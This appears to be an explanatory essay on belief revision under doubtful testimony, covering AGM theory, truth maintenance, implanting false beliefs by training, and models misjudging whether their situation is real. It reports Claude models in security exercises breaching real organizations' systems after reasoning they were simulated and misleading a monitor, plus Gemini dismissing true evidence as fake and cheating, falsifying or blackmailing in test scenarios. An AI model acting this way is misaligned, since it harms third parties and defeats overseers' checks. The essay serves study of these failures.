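Revision combines the other two operations. To revise by a sentence, the machine first contracts by the sentence's negation and then expands by the sentence. AGM also requires that the new sentence always be in the result, a condition called Success. Booth, Fermé and colleagues, in *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic*, call the idea behind it the "primacy of update." It suits legal codes, which Alchourrón and Makinson had studied earlier, much better than doubtful web pages, because a new statute takes effect whether or not anyone finds it plausible.

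Suppose the planner has three beliefs:

1. The inspector passed the bridge yesterday.
2. If a bridge passes inspection, it is open the next day.
3. The ferry leaves every hour.

The planner's first two beliefs imply that the bridge is open. An anonymous page then reports that it is closed. Under AGM, the planner must accept this and give up the first belief or the second, while the third can stay. Gärdenfors proposed giving up the least "entrenched" belief, meaning the one least useful for explaining and predicting. General laws usually outrank single facts, so the planner would keep its rule about inspections. But the rule and the closure together imply that the bridge didn't pass, so the planner would drop its belief about the inspector because of an anonymous page that never mentioned the inspector.

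Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility limited revision*, dropped the requirement of Success. In their approach, the machine revises its beliefs in the usual way if the new sentence belongs to a set of sentences it considers credible, and otherwise changes nothing. Garapa, in *Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, added a middle course for reports that are too weak to accept but strong enough to cast doubt. The machine removes whatever contradicts such a report without adding the report. The table shows what each treatment does to the planner's beliefs if the planner keeps its rule about inspections.

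| Treatment of the report | Is the bridge open? | Did it pass inspection? | Does the ferry leave every hour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it | No | No | Yes |
| Let it cast doubt | Undecided | Undecided | Yes |
| Ignore it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle row is the sensible choice if the page is right about as often as the planner's own reasoning. It also leads naturally to hedging, since the planner no longer assumes anything about the bridge.

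These models have two gaps as accounts of testimony. First, they attach credibility to sentences, so "the bridge is closed" is equally credible from the road department and from a ferry company unless the designer adds something about sources. Second, one condition that Hansson and colleagues considered makes every sentence credible if the machine's beliefs don't rule it out, so a machine that satisfied it would accept the first thing it read on a new subject. Garapa's middle level avoids this second problem because a weak report on a new subject can leave the machine's beliefs unchanged.

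A designer can also keep Success, the rule that new information is always accepted, and change the input. If the planner takes "the page reports a closure" as its input, it can safely accept that every time and decide separately whether the bridge is closed.

### Keeping a record of where beliefs came from

Another awkward feature of AGM is Recovery, which requires that a machine that removes a sentence from its beliefs and later adds it back must regain every belief it lost in the removal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. You read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells you that the book is a novel, so you stop believing that she had any children. Then a reliable source tells you that she did have a child. Under Recovery, you would again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, though your only evidence for either was the novel.

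A belief set contains sentences but not the reasons for them. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems, from 1979, address this by storing each belief with its justifications, which list the other beliefs it rests on. When such a system drops a belief, it finds the others that depended on it and withdraws those that have no other support.

Suppose the planner reads on a traffic page that the bridge is closed. It concludes that the ferry will be crowded, that one truck should leave an hour early, and that the detour will be slow. Its own trucks confirm that the detour is slow. The planner then learns that the ferry company runs the page. If it has recorded its justification for each belief, it can withdraw the closure, the crowded ferry and the early departure but keep the slow detour. Without that record, it would have to either keep or reconsider all of them.

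The system must also prevent beliefs from supporting each other in a circle. The planner might have inferred from the closure that traffic was slow on a second road, and later used the slow traffic as evidence of the closure. Once the page is gone, the system should not keep either belief just because the other supports it.

If a page turns out to be worthless, the machine should return to the probability it would have had without that page, rather than believe the opposite of what the page claimed. For example, the three traffic pages each multiplied the odds of a closure by 4, which together raised the planner's probability to 98.5 percent. If the planner discards one page, it divides the odds by 4, and the probability falls to 94 percent. If it then finds that a second page had copied the discarded one, it divides by 4 again, and the probability falls to 80 percent. The planner can make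 these corrections only if it stored each page's contribution separately, along with any sign that one page was the source of another.

Only later versions of NELL, the program that collected facts from the web, could withdraw mistakes. Withdrawing them is harder for a language model, because training mixes the effects of all its documents into the same weights, with no separate record of what it learned from each website.

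### How deeply training implants a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how firmly language models hold false claims that researchers put into them. They used 24 claims in four groups, from plausible recent events to absurdities such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they had a model write 40,000 varied documents set in a world where it was true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with stating the claim in the model's instructions and with directly editing the weights that seemed to store the fact.

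A model that had only memorized a claim would repeat it when asked but not use it elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues therefore gave the model indirect tasks, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its recent training had included something false and instructed it to reason from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four rounds.

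Direct editing worked poorly throughout. Models given the claim in their instructions used it in the tasks but often gave it up when challenged, much as someone might accept a premise without believing it. Models trained on the documents used the claim and usually defended it, except for some of the most absurd claims. The gravity model applied the false law to physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

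Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason at increasing length about whether its knowledge was reliable, but none of four ways of extending the reasoning consistently weakened its false beliefs. In one case the model noted that 350°F was common advice and still settled on 450°F. It changed its position partway through in at most about 10 percent of cases. A machine that doubts its own memory therefore can't rely on reflection to find the error and needs outside evidence.

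Slocum and colleagues had some success detecting implanted falsehoods from a model's internal activity. They first trained simple classifiers to use that activity to tell true statements from false ones, but these mostly labeled the implanted claims true and the original facts false. Classifiers trained specifically to catch implanted falsehoods in a smaller model found most of them, but missed the most plausible. These classifiers needed examples already marked as false, which a standalone machine wouldn't have for a lie it hadn't discovered.

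When Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, the model learned the claim about equally well. It mattered much more whether the documents were consistent with one another and stated the claim directly. This counts against the earlier suggestion by Krasheninnikov and colleagues that models learn during training to trust reliable sources more, at least in this extreme setting, where thousands of documents supported a single claim. In ordinary training, a model that sees a false claim usually also sees documents that state the truth.

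### Labels that training ignores

Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in only the most absurd claims. The model could recognize such documents as untrustworthy when asked about them, but it learned from them anyway.

Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and their colleagues followed this up in 2026 and named the effect negation neglect. They invented six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. They wrote documents that presented each claim as true, added several sentences before and after the text to say that the claim was false, and trained the model Qwen3.5-397B on them. They used fifty questions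 per claim to measure the belief rate, the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without labels | 92.4% |
| Training on documents labeled false | 88.6% |
| Training on labeled documents that also gave the true facts | 39.9% |
| Labeled documents to read in a conversation, without training | 15.3% |

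The labels removed less than 4 points of a 90-point effect, and repeating them around every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't solve the problem either. Specific corrections, such as naming Noah Lyles as the real winner, reduced the effect much more, though they worked less well for more plausible claims. The model interpreted the labels well enough when the same documents were given in a conversation, so the failure comes from how training processes them.

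The wording of a denial mattered more than its emphasis. When new documents put the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win," belief was 0 percent for one of the two claims tested and 7 percent for the other, that an invented man was a dentist. The model denied the dentist claim when asked open questions but still wrote "dentist" when it had to fill in a blank, probably because the name and the word had so often appeared together.

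Other labels also failed to prevent belief. A smaller Qwen model's average belief rate rose from 12 percent to more than 97 percent after training on documents that labeled the claims as fictional or as having a 3 percent chance of being true.

Mayne and colleagues think that training favors solutions in which the model treats the claims in its documents as true. In one experiment, they trained a model on labeled documents saying that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, along with 150 questions whose answers didn't support the claim. The model learned to predict the documents as well as before while denying the eruption, so it could represent the claim as false. But when the researchers removed the questions and continued training, the model quickly went back to believing in the eruption. It is still unclear why training has this bias.

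One objection is that language models know Harry Potter is fictional, so ordinary training must be able to teach them that a text is fiction. They may learn this from the many other documents that discuss the books as books, whereas Mayne and colleagues' models had seen few or no documents that treated the invented claims correctly. Retracted papers are more worrying, because a retraction is often just a notice at the top of an unchanged text. In rough early tests, the researchers found models that repeated a retracted paper's conclusion when asked about its subject, but knew about the retraction when asked about the paper. Training on copies from before the retraction could also explain this.

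What a model reads in a conversation can displace things it knows, so doubtful claims can still cause errors if they are kept out of the weights and the model reads them, with their labels, only when it needs them. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading material, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. The model's earlier consistency therefore did not show that its beliefs were stable.

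Xu and colleagues found that a better sign of stability is whether the model also answers related questions correctly. For a fact about a mathematician's post, these might be questions about the rest of that person's career. In one set of tests, the same model lost 17.6 points of accuracy on the facts whose related facts it knew best, and 28.8 points on those whose related facts it knew worst. A machine could use this to decide which memories to keep when a new report contradicts them. But a well-connected belief may be hard to dislodge even if it is false, since Slocum and colleagues' false claims also came with detailed and consistent related information.

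If a standalone machine does train on its own reading, it should first rewrite the material, turning "the following is false: the bridge has reopened" into "the bridge has not reopened." It should also keep a list of the documents it used and a copy of its weights from before training. If it later finds that the ferry company wrote some of those documents, it can restore the old copy and train again without them.

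## When the claim is about the machine's own situation

A machine restored from an old copy of its weights has an outdated idea of the date. It depends on others to tell it the current date, whether its surroundings are real, and whether anyone will keep the promises made to it. These claims are the hardest to check, because whoever makes them often controls all the evidence the machine could use to check them.

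Suppose the route planner's developers copy it onto a test computer and replay last winter's data. The road department's page, the bus company's records and the trucks' position signals will all agree. Agreement is good evidence when the sources are independent, but on the test computer all three come through a single channel and would agree just as well if the developers had made everything up. If nine copies of the planner run on recordings, one directs real trucks, and all ten receive the same kind of data, each copy should put the chance that it is directing real trucks at 10 percent.

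Language models have made opposite mistakes about their own situation. One rejected a true statement about the date, and others continued to accept a false statement that they were in a simulation.

### A true date taken for a trick

On November 17, 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's model Gemini 3 a day before its release. Its training text ended in 2024, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. According to BusinessGhana, Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results from 2025. Gemini answered that these were AI-generated fakes and pointed to details in the images as supposed evidence. Karpathy then noticed that the model's search tool was off. Once the tool was on, Gemini looked up the headlines, found that they were true and accepted the date.

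An earlier version made a similar mistake. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, an April 2025 post on a Google developer forum, a user describes the model attributing some 2025 dates to a faulty computer clock. When the user questioned this, the model apologized but then described April 2025 as about a year away.

Access to search didn't fully solve the problem. In early 2026, users reported that Gemini 3 Pro still treated real news as satire, an alternate reality or test material, even when it had found the news through its own searches. It usually gave a sensible answer eventually, but only after reasoning at length as if the present were hypothetical.

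### A false simulation taken for the truth

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model has to find hidden information on a fictional company's computers. The models were told that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew.

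Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, put most of the blame on the set-up. It judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure," the harness being the software that runs the test. It said that the models, given what the testers had told them, "arguably reasonably" believed that the real systems they found were simulated. But it also described a warning sign early in Claude Mythos 5's run, when the model reasoned that if this were the real internet, its plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay." The model then decided that it was in a simulation after all, partly because, like Gemini, it took the correct year shown on the systems, 2026, as evidence that they were fake.

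A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But it also said the set-up had contributed. The false statement about internet access may have led the models to doubt that the systems were real, and one fictional target had the same name as a real website.

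In September, Anthropic withdrew its first explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed." After more tests, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

In the clearest test, Anthropic took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received from the systems it was dealing with and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said that a system was real at only 1 percent of its steps. At 72 percent it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and at the rest it didn't address the question. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the fresh copies hadn't read that there was no internet access, and because a model may notice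 something without writing it down. A well-founded prior can also outweigh one surprising output, but hundreds of outputs against it should overturn it.

Mythos 5 also became more certain of this belief as the run went on. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked it whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88 percent of its answers that they might. By the time it carried out the plan, it almost never did, although signs of a real internet had continued to appear. In a separate comparison, it acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time when the question was described as a private note and 13 percent otherwise, which suggests that its answers depended on more than the evidence. Tools for reading the model's internal activity found weak signs of doubts that it didn't express.

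Mythos 5's account of its situation also misled a monitoring system built on a language model. When Anthropic gave the monitor the record, it flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

Anthropic called the configuration error the "proximate cause" and said the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been sealed off as intended. It counted the models' behavior as a second failure, which its pre-release testing had missed. These judgments are compatible, since either a sealed exercise or a more careful model would have prevented the harm. Anthropic gave no figure for the set-up's share of the fault. The false statement is probably not the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the live internet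 in a test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access. Anthropic was investigating its own models, and it has agreed to an independent inquiry by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

### Theories that explain everything

Gemini and Mythos 5 each protected a prior belief with a theory that could explain any evidence against it. Gemini's theory was that Karpathy was forging the evidence, and Mythos 5's was that the testers had built a copy of the internet.

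Gemini's first mistake was its prior about the current date. People can't use a model until its developers finish training it, some time after collecting its last document. Suppose a model's data ends in December 2024, its developers release it six months later, and people then use it steadily for a year and a half. Its conversations will take place between the middle of 2025 and the end of 2026, on average around March 2026. Before seeing any evidence, the model should therefore treat 2025 or 2026 as almost certain and 2024 as nearly impossible.

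Suppose Gemini instead starts out 99 percent sure that it is 2024 and that the user is a forger. A forger would supply articles dated 2025, and so would an honest user in 2025. Each article therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and even a hundred of them would leave the model about 99 percent sure that it is 2024. But suppose the model uses a search tool that the user doesn't control, and there is only one chance in 10,000 that a forger could have tampered with it. Finding many news sites dated 2025 would then multiply the odds that it is 2025 by 10,000, making the model 99 percent sure that it is 2025.

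Mythos 5 had a more reasonable prior, because most exercises that testers describe as sealed are sealed. Suppose that in 9,989 of 10,000 such exercises, the model can reach only a few invented machines. In ten others, someone has left the internet open by mistake, and in the last one, the testers have built a convincing copy of the whole internet. The statement "you have no internet access" is then true in 99.9 percent of the exercises. But once the model reaches thousands of working websites, it can rule out the 9,989 ordinary exercises. Ten of the remaining eleven are connected to the real internet, so the model should be 91 percent sure that the statement is false.

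The one-in-10,000 figure is the weak point in this calculation, because nobody needs to copy the internet in advance if a language model can make up each page when the machine requests it. Anthropic's own simulated tests work much like this. Models also encounter many such simulations in training, which Anthropic suggests may bias them toward assuming a simulation whenever they are uncertain. It found training tasks in which Mythos 5 correctly concluded that a website was fake and used this to excuse reckless or dishonest actions. A prior learned from those tasks would be accurate for similar tasks, but far too high for a machine that might be dealing with real companies.

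Realistic surroundings shouldn't make a machine more confident that it is in a simulation, even if it has a high prior for one. A perfect simulation would look exactly as real as the world does, so realistic details are at most as likely in a simulation as in the real world, and less likely if simulators sometimes get details wrong. Mythos 5 made this mistake when it found many real web domains and concluded that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment."

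To tell the two apart, a machine needs an observation that would be hard to fake. It could ask a website to sign a fresh random number with the site's secret key, which a program inventing pages couldn't do. An internal Anthropic research model, involved in another of the incidents, tried something similar and found that a security certificate matched a genuine one. But some replies came back suspiciously fast, and the model concluded that the whole internet was a replica. It judged 31 percent of the evidence it gathered while considering the question to be signs of a real system, whereas a fresh copy judged 66 percent of the same evidence that way. The model later came across the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5 percent of the time, so it may have stopped by luck.

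No observation can rule out a tester who also controls the tools the machine uses to check signatures. The probability that such a tester exists stays what it was at the start, which should be low unless the machine has a specific reason to expect one.

A machine can recognize that its situation is real and still hold on to a convenient belief about it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. Evidence that the company was real couldn't test that assumption. When Anthropic replayed the episode with a record showing that the business had existed for years, the model still acted against the company's site 67 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent before. The figure was 23 percent when a notice on the site forbade access, with most of the remaining activity being reading pages, and zero when the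 instructions directly prohibited such action.

### Acting acceptably in either case

A machine that can't tell whether its surroundings are real can sometimes choose an action that is acceptable either way. Suppose that solving an exercise earns 1 point, harming a real organization loses 1,000, and stopping to report a problem earns 0. By the rule for acceptance thresholds, the machine should go ahead only if it is more than 99.9 percent sure that everything is simulated. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5 percent. Asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent. Even at 1 percent, going ahead would lose about 9 points on average, so Mythos 5 could have decided to stop without settling whether it was in a simulation.

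The same approach works for the date. Gemini could have said that its training text ended in 2024, that it couldn't look up the date, and that it would use the one Karpathy had given. Its answers would then have been useful if Karpathy was telling the truth, and a false date would have done no harm.

This policy would also make tests more informative. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied Gemini in invented scenarios that tempted it to falsify records, cheat at a guessing game or blackmail someone. Its overall rate of unethical behavior was only slightly lower in runs where its reasoning clearly treated the scenario as artificial. It behaved better when its reasoning treated the scenario as a possible trap or safety test, but worse when it treated the scenario as a puzzle or a role in a simulation with no consequences. The team notes that this doesn't prove the model's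 view of the scenario caused its behavior. But if it did, a test could make the model look safer or more dangerous than it would be in real use. This uncertainty would disappear if the model acted the same way under every interpretation.

The main objection is that caution has drawbacks. Developers test whether a model can break into computers so that they know what safeguards it needs, and they make the targets realistic on purpose. A model that refused to attack any target that might be real could fail such a test and seem less capable than it is. The same caution could also disrupt ordinary work, where a model that stops at every doubt will usually stop unnecessarily.

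Anthropic faced this trade-off when it trained Mythos 5. It made one version with some tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't finish, and a second version without them. There was weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose that one. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake and no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for the laziness. In a later experiment, it trained a copy from midway through Mythos 5's training with a larger set of such tasks. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where 10 is the most biased, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

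Testers can reduce this problem by replacing claims with instructions. After the incidents, Anthropic advised its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." If a configuration error leaves the internet open, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false, and a model that discovers this must work out what else is false. Anthropic also asks testers to list the systems a model may attack, so the model can use its full ability on them without deciding whether they are real.

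A model also needs an acceptable way to stop. In one of the incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise after its target became unreachable. The exit command didn't work, and the model tried seven more times. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working exit and a promise of no penalty, the model gave up every time within four steps of losing its target. But an exit isn't always enough. When Google DeepMind told Gemini that it could give up on the guessing game, the model cheated somewhat less but still often.

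Instructions can also lose their effect as a model keeps working. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time if a reminder of its limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent if it had taken three more steps since then. A separate program should therefore repeat the limits or block the action just before a model takes a harmful action that can't be undone.

When both mistakes are serious, there may be no policy that is acceptable in either case. If the planner receives a message that a bridge has collapsed, then another calling this a drill, it can hold its trucks for ten minutes with little harm. But if one of the trucks is carrying a donor kidney, the delay could also kill someone, and the planner has to estimate which message is true.

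### Promises a machine has reason to believe

Developers may want a model to believe them about more than the date. For example, they might offer it something in return for revealing that its goals differ from theirs, or for showing its full ability on a test. The model would have to trust them to keep their promise. But developers routinely put models in invented situations, so a model that receives such an offer has good reason to suspect an experiment.

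Suppose a company makes ten sincere offers and its researchers make 10,000 fake ones that look the same. A model that receives one of these offers should put the probability that it is sincere at about 0.1 percent, however warmly it is worded. The company can raise that probability only by making fewer fake offers or by marking the sincere ones with something that is hard to copy.

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden makes three proposals that would do this or make it less necessary:

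- Developers would not lie to models in situations where they might want to make an honest deal, or stage false versions of those situations.
- They would choose a particular string of characters, the honesty string, and never lie to a model in any text that includes it, apart from the first stage of training.
- They would compensate a model that harmed its own interests by helping them, especially if they had deceived it.

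Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules a company could adopt. The company would put the statements it vouches for inside a pair of tags. Software would remove the tags from anything users or most employees send to the model, and a compliance officer would review every use and publish a report each quarter. The company would keep the weights of its deployed models and records of the deceptions so it could pay compensation later.

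The filter would have to work very well. If 1 percent of the 10,000 fake offers got through with tags, there would be 100 tagged fakes to ten sincere offers, and a tagged offer would have only a 9 percent chance of being sincere. If only one fake got through, the chance would be 91 percent.

The rules would also restrict research. Researchers learn a lot by testing models in strange situations, including ones where the model doesn't know who made it or even that it is an AI. A model in that state can't apply its developer's honesty policy. Forethought's draft allows these experiments but forbids deceptive offers of cooperation in them. It makes an exception for models that must withstand every possible input, and lets researchers test those models with false statements even inside the tags. Those models would have to learn not to trust the tags. Finnveden accepts that developers will sometimes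 have to choose between a model they can test on everything and one that can believe what they tell it.

A more serious doubt is that the developer stating the policy also controls what the model sees, and could invent the policy, the quarterly reports and a history of promises kept. Finnveden proposes publishing the commitment early, so that people discuss it widely online and later models are trained on those discussions. Faking thousands of arguments among strangers would take far more work than faking one announcement, and a capable model might detect the fakes. The discussions could therefore give the model good evidence that the developer made the commitment, but weaker evidence that the developer will keep it.

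Cryptography doesn't yet solve this problem. A developer could sign its promises with a secret key, but Finnveden knows of no way for a language model to check the signature without an outside tool, which the developer could tamper with. A model also can't rely on the courts because, as Forethought notes, no law protects AI systems from fraud.

If the developer promised to compensate a model for any harm it suffered by trusting an offer, it would matter less whether the model could tell that the offer was genuine. But the model would still have to believe the promise. The promise would also mean little to a model that cares only about the coming year, and Finnveden concedes that no company could match what a model might hope to gain by seizing power.

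A record of keeping promises is probably the best evidence a developer can offer, and developers have only begun to build one. Finnveden criticizes an earlier experiment in which a model confessed and the researchers did nothing in return. In a later experiment, Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal for revealing its disagreements with its training. The researchers kept their main commitments, although the instructions contained false statements about how Anthropic trained Claude. Finnveden suggests telling the model in such cases that some of what it has read may be untrue but that the specific promises will be kept.

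These proposals all address honesty, but a developer can be sincerely wrong. The people who told the Claude models that they had no internet access believed it. They could have put that claim inside honesty tags without breaking any rule, and the models would have had even more reason to dismiss the signs that it was false.
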